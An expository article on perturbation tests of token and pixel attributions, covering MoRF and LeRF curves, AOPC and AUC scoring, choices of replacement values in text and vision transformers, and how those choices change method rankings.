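# Perturbation tests of token attributions: AOPC curves and hidden-state distance in language and vision models

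## What a token-perturbation test is

A token-perturbation test checks an explanation of a neural network's output for one input. Many explanation methods score each piece of the input by how much it contributed to the output, such as the classification of a film review as positive. The test removes pieces in the order of their scores and reruns the model. If the scores are right, removing high-scoring pieces should change the output much more than removing low-scoring ones. Researchers have run such tests since 2015, first on image classifiers and later on language models, mostly to compare explanation methods.

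### Tokens, hidden states and attributions

The models here are mostly transformers, the type of network used in current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and square patches in images. BERT-base, an older language model used in much of this literature, takes at most 512 tokens. The image classifier ViT-base divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

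The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "brilliant" depends on the words around it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. BERT and ViT also add a classification token (CLS) at the front, which represents no word or patch and gathers information from the other tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) note in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that only the final hidden state of this token enters the classification head. A model that generates text usually has no CLS token and predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

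The last layer, or readout, turns that hidden state into logits, one unbounded number per class (or per possible next token). The softmax function then converts logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 0.90.

An attribution method takes the model, the input and the output to explain, and returns a score for each token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the parts of the input. In many methods, a negative score means that the token counted against the output. Attention-based methods derive the scores from the attention weights, which set how strongly each position draws on every other. Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the output would change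 if a token's vector changed slightly. Occlusion methods remove one token at a time and use the resulting drop in the output as that token's score.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones). Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with, and that the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer until someone states those assumptions. Anyone who wants to use an attribution still needs a reason to choose one method over another.

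### Faithfulness and plausibility

Perturbation tests are usually justified as tests of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on a particular input. A perturbation test records the model's behaviour when its input is altered, so any conclusion about its internal reasoning requires a further inference.

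Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road, where a classifier may have learned to recognise cars partly by the road under them. An explanation that highlights the road is then faithful, but it scores lower if the evaluator compares it with a box that a person drew around the car. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make a similar point with a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible, but it leaves out the gaps on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

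So agreement with human annotation measures only plausibility, a point that *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) makes about attribution methods in particular. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. For example, US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to give the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that when a machine-learning model made the decision, those reasons must reflect what the model actually relied on.

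The true importance of each token to a trained deep network is normally unknown, so an attribution cannot be checked against it directly. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, call it generally impossible to collect such ground truth, because an expert would first have to understand how the network decides, which is what the attribution is meant to explain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers approach through proxies, each with its own assumptions. One of those proxies is to remove tokens and observe how the output changes.

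### The test on a six-word review

Take the review "A dull plot but brilliant acting", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

1. Score the tokens. The attribution method returns 0.50 for "brilliant", 0.15 for "acting", 0.12 for "but", 0.02 for "plot", 0.01 for "a" and −0.30 for "dull".
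2. Rank them by score, from "brilliant" down to "dull".
3. Remove them in that order, cumulatively: "brilliant" alone, then "brilliant" and "acting", and so on until nothing is left. In this example a neutral mask token takes the place of each removed word.
4. Rerun the model after each removal and record the probability of "positive". The class stays fixed even if the model changes its verdict along the way.
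5. Summarise the resulting curve in one number, for instance the average drop from 0.90.

A test can remove tokens from the highest score to the lowest, called most relevant first (MoRF), or from the lowest to the highest, called least relevant first (LeRF). The table shows both orders.

| Words removed | MoRF: word just removed | Probability of "positive" | LeRF: word just removed | Probability of "positive" |
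|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 1 | brilliant | 0.35 | dull | 0.96 |
| 2 | acting | 0.28 | a | 0.96 |
| 3 | but | 0.20 | plot | 0.95 |
| 4 | plot | 0.18 | but | 0.95 |
| 5 | a | 0.17 | acting | 0.93 |
| 6 | dull | 0.50 | brilliant | 0.50 |

The average drop over the six removals is 0.62 in the MoRF order and 0.025 in the LeRF order, which is the pattern a good attribution should give. The perturbation curve (the recorded quantity plotted against the share of tokens removed) need not fall at every step. Removing "dull" raises the probability in both columns because that word was evidence against the verdict. Both columns start with the intact review and end with the fully masked one, so their first and last values are the same, and an attribution can affect only the values in between.

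An average drop of 0.62 means little by itself. A model may lose confidence when almost any words are removed, so a careful test also removes tokens in random order, several times, and compares the drops. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, averaged ten random runs per dataset. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens that attention ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.034 for random tokens. Without the random baseline, the attention result would look like weak evidence of faithfulness. Removing the tokens ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, lowered the probability by 0.212. In 2015 experiments by Samek and colleagues, gradient-based maps did worse than random on one set of scene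 photographs.

Logistic regression offers a check on the test itself, because each word has a fixed weight and the true ranking is therefore known. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained such a model on film reviews and removed up to ten words in various orders. The average drop was 0.007 for random words, 0.317 for LIME with 500 altered copies of each review, 0.369 for LIME with 5,000, and 0.372 for the true order. The test thus ranked the true order first and the better LIME approximation above the worse one. This is reassuring, but a linear model is the easy case. In a transformer, the effect of one word depends on which others are present, and a single ranking may not capture that at all.

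### Three choices in every test

The procedure above leaves three choices to the experimenter. The first is the removal operator, the rule for taking a token away. The experimenter can delete a word or replace it with a mask token, and can set an image patch to grey, blur it or fill it with noise. The second is the quantity to measure, which may be the probability of the predicted class, its logit, the accuracy over a whole dataset, or the distance moved by the final hidden state, which the readout turns into logits. The third is the summary, which may be an average drop, an area under the curve, or the share of tokens that had to be removed before the predicted class changed.

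Shanklin and colleagues make a similar division more formally. They define any faithfulness measure in this family as a set of comparisons between the original input and altered ones, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a rule for aggregating the assessments. The removal operator and the removal order determine the comparisons. They also show that these choices matter by proving that two standard measures, comprehensiveness (the drop when the top-ranked tokens are removed) and sufficiency (the drop when only those tokens are kept), can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

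In the film review, removing "brilliant" and "acting" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.62. Keeping only those two words leaves the probability at 0.95, which gives a sufficiency of −0.05. Lower sufficiency is better, so the attribution scores well on both measures. If the review had instead praised the acting twice in different words, either phrase alone would be enough to keep the model's prediction the same. An attribution that found only one of them would then score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness.

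### Where the test came from

Token-perturbation tests descend from pixel flipping, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They inverted pixels in the order of their scores and tracked how the prediction changed. When they flipped the pixels that counted against the class 8 in pictures of a 3, the prediction eventually changed to 8.

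Samek and colleagues generalised this to colour photographs in the same year, and introduced the MoRF procedure and the AOPC score, the area over the perturbation curve. They replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, 15.7% of its area, with random values, using 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, outperformed a gradient-based method and a third technique on all three datasets. LRP was the group's own method, but they argued that the test's design did not favour it, because removing regions does not use the principle behind LRP.

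Arras and colleagues were deleting words from text by 2016, but their procedure needed each document's correct label. Nguyen removed that need by ranking words for the class the model had predicted. Nguyen computed AOPC and a simpler measure, the share of words deleted before the prediction flips. For a small neural network on film reviews, that share was 68% when words were deleted in random order and about 6% when the best attributions set the order.

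DeYoung and colleagues then made comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard in language work, averaging each over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Their film-review results show that a more plausible attribution can be less faithful. Attention scored 0.417 for agreement with the words human annotators had marked, while LIME scored 0.280, barely better than the 0.259 for random scores. Yet removing LIME's top tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random tokens.

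Image researchers use different terms. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a deletion metric, which is the area under a MoRF curve, and an insertion metric, which starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. Insertion is LeRF in reverse, because an image containing only its top ten patches is the same whether someone added those ten or removed all the others. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses this equivalence to convert one pair of metrics into the other. The equivalence requires the same replacement value in both directions, but Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion.

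Work on vision transformers introduced a third set of names, positive perturbation for MoRF and negative perturbation for LeRF. Chefer, Gur and Wolf applied both tests to ViT-base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the area under the accuracy curve while masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Their own method scored 17.0 in the positive test, where low is good, and 54.2 in the negative test, where high is good. Raw attention scored 24.0 and 45.6. A version of LRP scored 41.9 and 43.5, so masking its top-ranked pixels first lowered accuracy only slightly more than masking them last. A random ranking would give equal areas on average, so the gap between the two curves can serve as a rough substitute for a random control when a study reports none. That experiment masked pixels, using patch scores smoothed over the image.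 Their follow-up on models that take images and text together, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), removed whole tokens.

The same scores are still used for text-generating models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports MoRF, LeRF and AOPC for a new attribution method, but labels a larger area under the MoRF probability curve as better. Usually a smaller area is better, because a good attribution makes the curve drop early.

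## How a token is removed, and how that choice changes the ranking

A transformer has no standard input that means "nothing here", so an experimenter who removes a token must put something else in its place. That substitute can itself affect the output. An attribution method that ranks first with one substitute can rank last with another, even when the model, the images and the attributions stay the same.

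### Removing words

The table shows what a model receives when different operators remove "brilliant" from "A dull plot but brilliant acting".

| Operator | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Five tokens, with "acting" moved from position 6 to position 5 |
| Mask token | Six tokens, with the mask token in position 5 |
| Unknown-word token | Six tokens, with the symbol for a word outside the vocabulary in position 5 |
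| Padding token | Six tokens, with the filler that normally brings short texts to a common length in position 5 |
| Zero embedding | Six positions, with zeros in place of the vector for "brilliant" |
| Substitute word | A complete sentence, such as "A dull plot but decent acting" |
| Blocked attention | The original six tokens, but no position can draw on position 5 |

Deleting a token changes the position of every word after it, and transformers use this position information. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting the most important token altered the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it with the unknown-word token did. The same paper advises against using the mask token. BERT-type models learn to predict a masked word from its context, so the model may partly restore a word such as "brilliant", making the measured drop too small.

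Researchers still use the mask token. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a paper on detecting dementia from text, masks high-scoring tokens and records the drop in the predicted probability of dementia as a deletion score. It also defines an insertion score, the rise in probability when those tokens are restored to the masked text. If nothing else is masked, restoring them gives back the original text, so the two scores are equal.

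A padding token normally comes with an attention mask that makes the model ignore it. If an experimenter inserts padding without the mask, the model processes a vector it wasn't trained to use. A zero embedding has a similar drawback, since no real word has that vector, and BERT still adds position information to it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a softer form of removal that randomly masks parts of each token's vector in proportion to its attribution score.

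Substitute words keep the text fluent but add their own meaning ("decent" is also mild praise). *ReAGent* (2024), an attribution method for text-generating models, replaces tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. With these replacements, it reached its stopping condition in 244 steps on average. With random words, or words of the same part of speech, it often needed thousands of steps, and its attributions were not consistently more faithful. With chat models, the experimenter can remove words by editing the prompt. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) replaces the words that a model has listed as important with "[REDACTED]". This works only if the model treats the marker as removed text.

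Blocking attention to a token requires no replacement value. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) changes the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed token, which avoids shifting positions or retokenising the text. The block has to apply from the first layer onwards, because otherwise other positions will already contain information from the token that the model can still use.

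### Removing image patches

Vision transformers allow cleaner deletion than is usually possible in text models. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues drop patches after the model has added position information but before the first attention layer, so the remaining patches keep their original positions and the model computes only with them. Their attribution method, TIS, is built on this kind of deletion, which they note does not transfer directly to hierarchical vision transformers such as Swin.

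Most image tests alter pixels instead, partly because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, cannot skip a region. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe this as averaging the model's output over possible replacements. If $x_S$ is the part of the image that stays and $X_{\bar S}$ is the filling for the rest, the output after removal is

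$$f_c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim q}\left[ f_c(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \right]$$

where $q$ is the distribution from which the filling comes. A marginal $q$ ignores the rest of the image, as when the filling is the average colour of the dataset or a piece of a random training image. A conditional $q$ depends on what remains, as when an algorithm extends the surrounding colours into the gap or a diffusion model paints in plausible content.

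A plain filling may change nothing, as when black pixels replace the black background of a handwritten digit. It may also produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may be arbitrary. Inpainting is meant to avoid such inputs. Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm in their 2020 review to avoid visual artefacts, and *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill regions of tissue images in cancer diagnosis.

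Inpainting can restore the feature that the test removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, but when the test removes the snow, the inpainting model paints in new snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the attribution gets a bad score. In another of the paper's examples, one attribution selected scattered pixels and another a coherent region, but the diffusion model reconstructed much the same picture from both, so they would get similar scores.

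### Step size, grouping and exempt tokens

The experimenter must also decide how much to remove at each step. Small steps give a detailed curve but require more computation. Englebert and colleagues used 224 steps on 5,000 images, or 1.12 million model runs for one attribution method, one replacement value and one removal order. Large steps require less computation but hide differences between methods. For instance, a 5% step on an image of 196 patches removes about ten patches at once, so their order within that group doesn't affect the score.

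Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Blücher and colleagues remove them in groups called superpixels, which are rectangular patches or regions that follow the outlines of objects. Removing single pixels can give misleading results, as Wang and Wang (2022) found in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Masking random pixels at first lowered the network's scores faster than masking those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions. Scores fell fastest when they masked random pixels within Grad-CAM's top-ranked area, so both the location of the pixels and how scattered they were affected the result.

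This is a particular hazard for tests on vision transformers, because changing 196 well-spaced pixels, 0.4% of the image, can alter every token in a ViT-base. Englebert and colleagues give an example with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, often black, to the real one. After 50 steps, removing pixels in the order it ranked them had affected areas all over a photograph of a bird and lowered the output faster than using TIS's ranking, although a person could still recognise the bird. Removing whole patches avoids the problem.

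Perturbation tests usually leave some tokens in place. A classifier such as BERT or ViT needs its CLS token to produce an answer, and TIS excludes this token from sampling. In a prompt, removing the instruction would change the task, so *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* redacts words only in the paragraph under assessment. Studies that exempt different tokens calculate "the top 20%" from different totals, so their scores are not directly comparable.

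### A linear model in which the order reverses

Picard and colleagues show that the replacement can change which attribution method is best even in a linear model, where it is clear how the output arises. In their example, the model is $f = 2a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, so the output is 1.2. Saliency uses the gradient as the score, which gives 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the input value, which gives 0.2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it ranks the inputs in the opposite order.

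| Operation on one input | Change in output if applied to $a$ | Change in output if applied to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Add noise averaging 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Replace it with noise averaging 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

Their first proposition covers setting inputs to zero. They define the Deletion score as the sum of the outputs after each removal, so lower is better. Removing $b$ first leaves outputs of 0.2 and 0, for a score of 0.2, while removing $a$ first leaves 1.0 and 0, for a score of 1.0. Gradient × Input ranks $b$ first, so it is optimal. So are Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE (which averages the model's outputs over many random masks), because they all rank the inputs of a linear model by weight times value.

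The second proposition states that when the experimenter adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, Saliency and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) have the lowest Deletion score. This contains a sign error, because adding positive noise to an input with a positive weight raises the output. Altering $a$ first gives average outputs of 2.2 and 2.7, a total of 4.9, whereas altering $b$ first gives 1.7 and 2.7, a total of 4.4. Saliency thus gets the higher, worse score. The proof in the appendix involves minimising a sum in which earlier inputs have larger multipliers, and such a sum is smallest when the smallest weights come first, not the largest. The written proof for zeroing omits a minus sign, which is why its conclusion is still correct. The reversal does hold in this example if the test measures only the size of the change, because zeroing changes the output most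 when applied to $b$, and adding noise changes it most when applied to $a$.

More generally, replacing an input $x_i$ with a value $r_i$ changes a linear model's output by $w_i(r_i - x_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight. The optimal ranking is therefore the one an attribution method produces when it uses the same $r_i$ as its reference. For example, a method that compares the image with a black one has an advantage in a test that blacks out pixels. Picard and colleagues replace pixels with noise in their experiments rather than adding noise to them, so the last row of the table matches their experiments more closely than their second proposition does.

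Wang and Wang discuss the same pair of methods but conclude instead that a test can fairly assess only attributions that measure the same thing as the test. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributes. This is a good answer for Saliency and Gradient × Input, but it does not help with choosing between black, grey and blurred replacements, since each is a defensible way to measure contribution.

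### Eleven replacements on deep networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a convolutional network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used eleven replacement values:

- black, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image;
- uniform or normally distributed noise;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
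- an image with either the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

Across 14,000 explanations, the ranking under the Deletion metric changed greatly with the choice of replacement. The rankings under Insertion, which here starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, were much steadier. A test on a ViT with 16-pixel patches used 6,000 explanations and nine replacements. Deletion was as unreliable as before, and Insertion depended on the replacement more than it had on the ResNet50.

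Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations with those for its nearest training image. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the Deletion score came from images close to the training data. They argue that Insertion, because it begins with a highly unfamiliar image, favours attributions that bring the network back to familiar input in the fewest steps. The rankings may therefore agree because they all measure this ability, so the researchers do not count Insertion's steadiness in its favour.

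Insertion results can also vary with the replacement. Englebert and colleagues compared eleven attribution methods on ViT-base using four replacements, including a blur, which is not in the list above. The table gives some of their Insertion scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Blur | Average colour | Black | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
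| TIS | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Integrated Gradients had the best score of all eleven methods with the blur and the worst with each of the other replacements. This is probably because a blurred image already shows the rough shape of the object, and the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients selects add the missing detail. On a black image, the same pixels are isolated dots. In the Deletion test, Integrated Gradients came first with all four replacements, but SmoothGrad tied for second when the replacement was the average colour and for ninth when it was the blur.

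Picard and colleagues propose that a good replacement should remove information without making the image too unfamiliar. They measured removal by how far the logits fell as the replacement covered more of the image. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data. Most were also not neutral, since the network often still predicted some class with high confidence when one of them filled the whole image.

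Their solution is to compute a separate replacement image for each model. They start with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, $r$, and adjust only the phases, $\varphi$, until the activations entering the last layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. If the activations reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The method uses the same image for every photograph, so unlike inpainting, it cannot restore the snow behind the husky.

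In their measurements, this replacement removed more information than the others for a given degree of unfamiliarity. But both measures depend on the network's late activations, which the procedure optimises directly, so the new replacement has some built-in advantage. A partly altered photograph also combines the original image with the replacement, and a replacement that produces zero activations on its own may not have a neutral effect in that combination. These results reasonably support using the new replacement, but they do not establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

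### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues had tried to solve the problem by changing the score rather than the replacement, because MoRF and LeRF can contradict each other. When removed regions were filled with pieces of training images, Integrated Gradients came first of three methods under MoRF and last under LeRF. When a diffusion model filled them, it came last under MoRF and first under LeRF. They found that rankings became more consistent when they sorted the test set-ups by how reliably the model handled the altered images, and that MoRF and LeRF were informative at opposite ends of that scale.

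Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) combines the two orders by subtracting one area under the curve from the other:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}$$

For the six-word review, the average probability after each removal is 0.875 in the LeRF order and 0.28 in the MoRF order, so SRG is 0.595. The subtraction cancels any effect a replacement has regardless of which tokens it removes. For example, if black patches lower the output wherever they are placed, the MoRF curve drops, which looks like evidence for the attribution, but the LeRF curve drops too. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) used SRG on a ViT in *There is More to Attention*. On ImageNet, a random map scored 0.02, a map that always marks the centre of the image scored 1.26, and the best attribution method scored 8.69.

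Blücher and colleagues report that SRG gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of filling, superpixels and model. But when Picard and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods with ten replacements on the ResNet50, the SRG ranking changed with the replacement. They suggest that the earlier study had not included replacements that remove a lot of information.

The scores from Englebert and colleagues, who also subtracted Deletion from Insertion, support Picard's group. With the blur, Integrated Gradients had the largest difference of the eleven methods, 0.38. With the average colour, black and random values, its differences were 0.11, 0.10 and 0.08, which ranked tenth each time. SRG removes the part of a replacement's effect that is the same for every removal order, but the score still depends on how the replacement interacts with the kind of pixels a method selects.

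### Attention masking on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared pixel replacement with attention masking in a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%. The black and white replacements were ten standard deviations below and above the mean intensity, outside the range of any real test scan. The table gives the area under the Deletion curve for selected methods, where lower is better.

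| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity of the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to out-of-distribution artefacts. The scores with black patches are consistent with that explanation. They are all close to 0.33, the confidence an even split among three classes would give, so a few black patches may have been enough to disrupt the model's prediction wherever they fell.

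They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their table gives weaker evidence for this. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM was always the worst of the attribution methods. The replacement mainly changed how clearly the test separated real attributions from random ones. The study covers one model with an accuracy of 0.57, so it cannot show whether attention masking is as helpful elsewhere.

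Whether the maps were specific to a class had a larger effect on the ranking. Some methods explain a particular class, while others, such as Attention Rollout, produce the same map for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its Deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, putting it behind Attention Rollout at 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead thus came from explaining a specific class. Poolpol and colleagues also say that results can depend on patch size and on whether confidence refers to the predicted or the true class, but they did not test either.

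### Choosing the settings to suit a method

If several acceptable settings rank different methods first, a researcher can search for the one that favours a preferred method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched for the settings that gave one attribution method the greatest advantage over two others. The search covered three step sizes, three replacements (uniform noise, normal noise and blur) and attributions with or without normalisation, for a total of 18 combinations, each based on common practice.

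On a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could win. Lower scores are better.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The scores can be compared only within a row because they appear to be sums over the removal steps, so halving the step size roughly doubles them. The search did not always succeed. On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first under every chosen combination, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. A research group can carry out the same search informally, without intending to cheat, if it tries a few settings and publishes the one in which its new method looks best. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*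 also notes that different evaluation strategies give conflicting rankings.

Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every acceptable combination and averaging the ranks, a measure they call Mean Resilience Rank. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that LRP is better. On handwritten digits, Saliency had the best score under the default settings but the worst average rank. The procedure multiplies the computation a test needs by the number of combinations, and the choice of acceptable combinations can still affect the result.

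## From output drops to a score: AOPC and AUC

Researchers usually reduce a perturbation curve to a single number with AOPC, which averages the drop in the output, or AUC, which averages the remaining output. The two mostly carry the same information, but researchers calculate each in several ways, and some of these differences change which attribution method ranks first.

### The average drop

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the score for an input $x$ with $N$ tokens as

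$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1:i})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, usually the probability of the predicted class, and $x_{\setminus 1:i}$ is the input without the first $i$ tokens in the removal order. Each term is the total drop in output from removing those $i$ tokens, measured against the intact input.

One of their examples is the linear model $f = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, where all four inputs equal 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. The output starts at 1.0. Each input contributes its weight, so the correct ranking is $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$.

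| Step | MoRF: input removed | Output | Drop | LeRF: input removed | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_4$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | $x_3$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | $x_1$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | $x_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | $x_3$ | 0.0 | 1.0 | $x_4$ | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | | | 0.75 | | | 0.50 |

The first input removed stays out for the rest of the test, so its contribution counts in all four drops. The second counts in three, the third in two and the last in one. The MoRF score is therefore (4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.75. AOPC gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, and in a linear model no other order gives a higher score than the correct one. Contributions no longer add up this way when the effect of one input depends on which others are still present.

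A score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that of a random order, which averages 0.625 because each input counts in an average of 2.5 of the four drops. Even the worst possible order scores 0.50, because every order ends by removing all the inputs.

*ICE* (2026) reports the same problem in tests on the reasoning steps that language models write before answering. It covers ten frontier models, six reasoning tasks and two metrics, or 120 configurations in total. The paper counts a comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as a pass and compares this with its own test, which requires the selected tokens to beat random ones in at least 55% of comparisons. The two tests disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the selected tokens passed on raw score but failed the comparison with random tokens. Their raw scores were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but random tokens scored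 about as high. The 44% depends on the paper's choice of 0.5 as the cutoff, but the result for random tokens does not.

### One curve, several scores

Researchers use the name AOPC for several different calculations. The table applies some of them to the linear model.

| Calculation | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four drops | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean including step zero | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Area by the trapezoidal rule | 0.625 | 0.375 |
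| Drop at a single cut, after half the inputs | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mean drop minus that of a random order | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The second row follows Samek and colleagues, who start their sum at step zero, where the drop is always zero, and divide by $L + 1$ for $L$ removals. This lowers every method's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The factor matters for short inputs, since a score of 0.75 becomes 0.60 with four removals, but it lowers scores by only 1% with the 100 removals in their experiments.

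The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area under them, so the first and last points get half the weight of the others.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines AOPC(k) at a single cut, as the average drop across examples after removing the top k% of features from each. Its formula also begins with $1/N$, but $N$ is the number of examples, whereas in Edin's formula it is the number of removal steps.

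*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attribution methods for models that read scanned documents, uses the approach in the last row, subtracting the score of a random order before ranking methods by AOPC. Samek and colleagues also plotted their AOPC values relative to random removal. The subtraction doesn't change the order of methods on a given model, but it shows immediately whether a method is better than chance.

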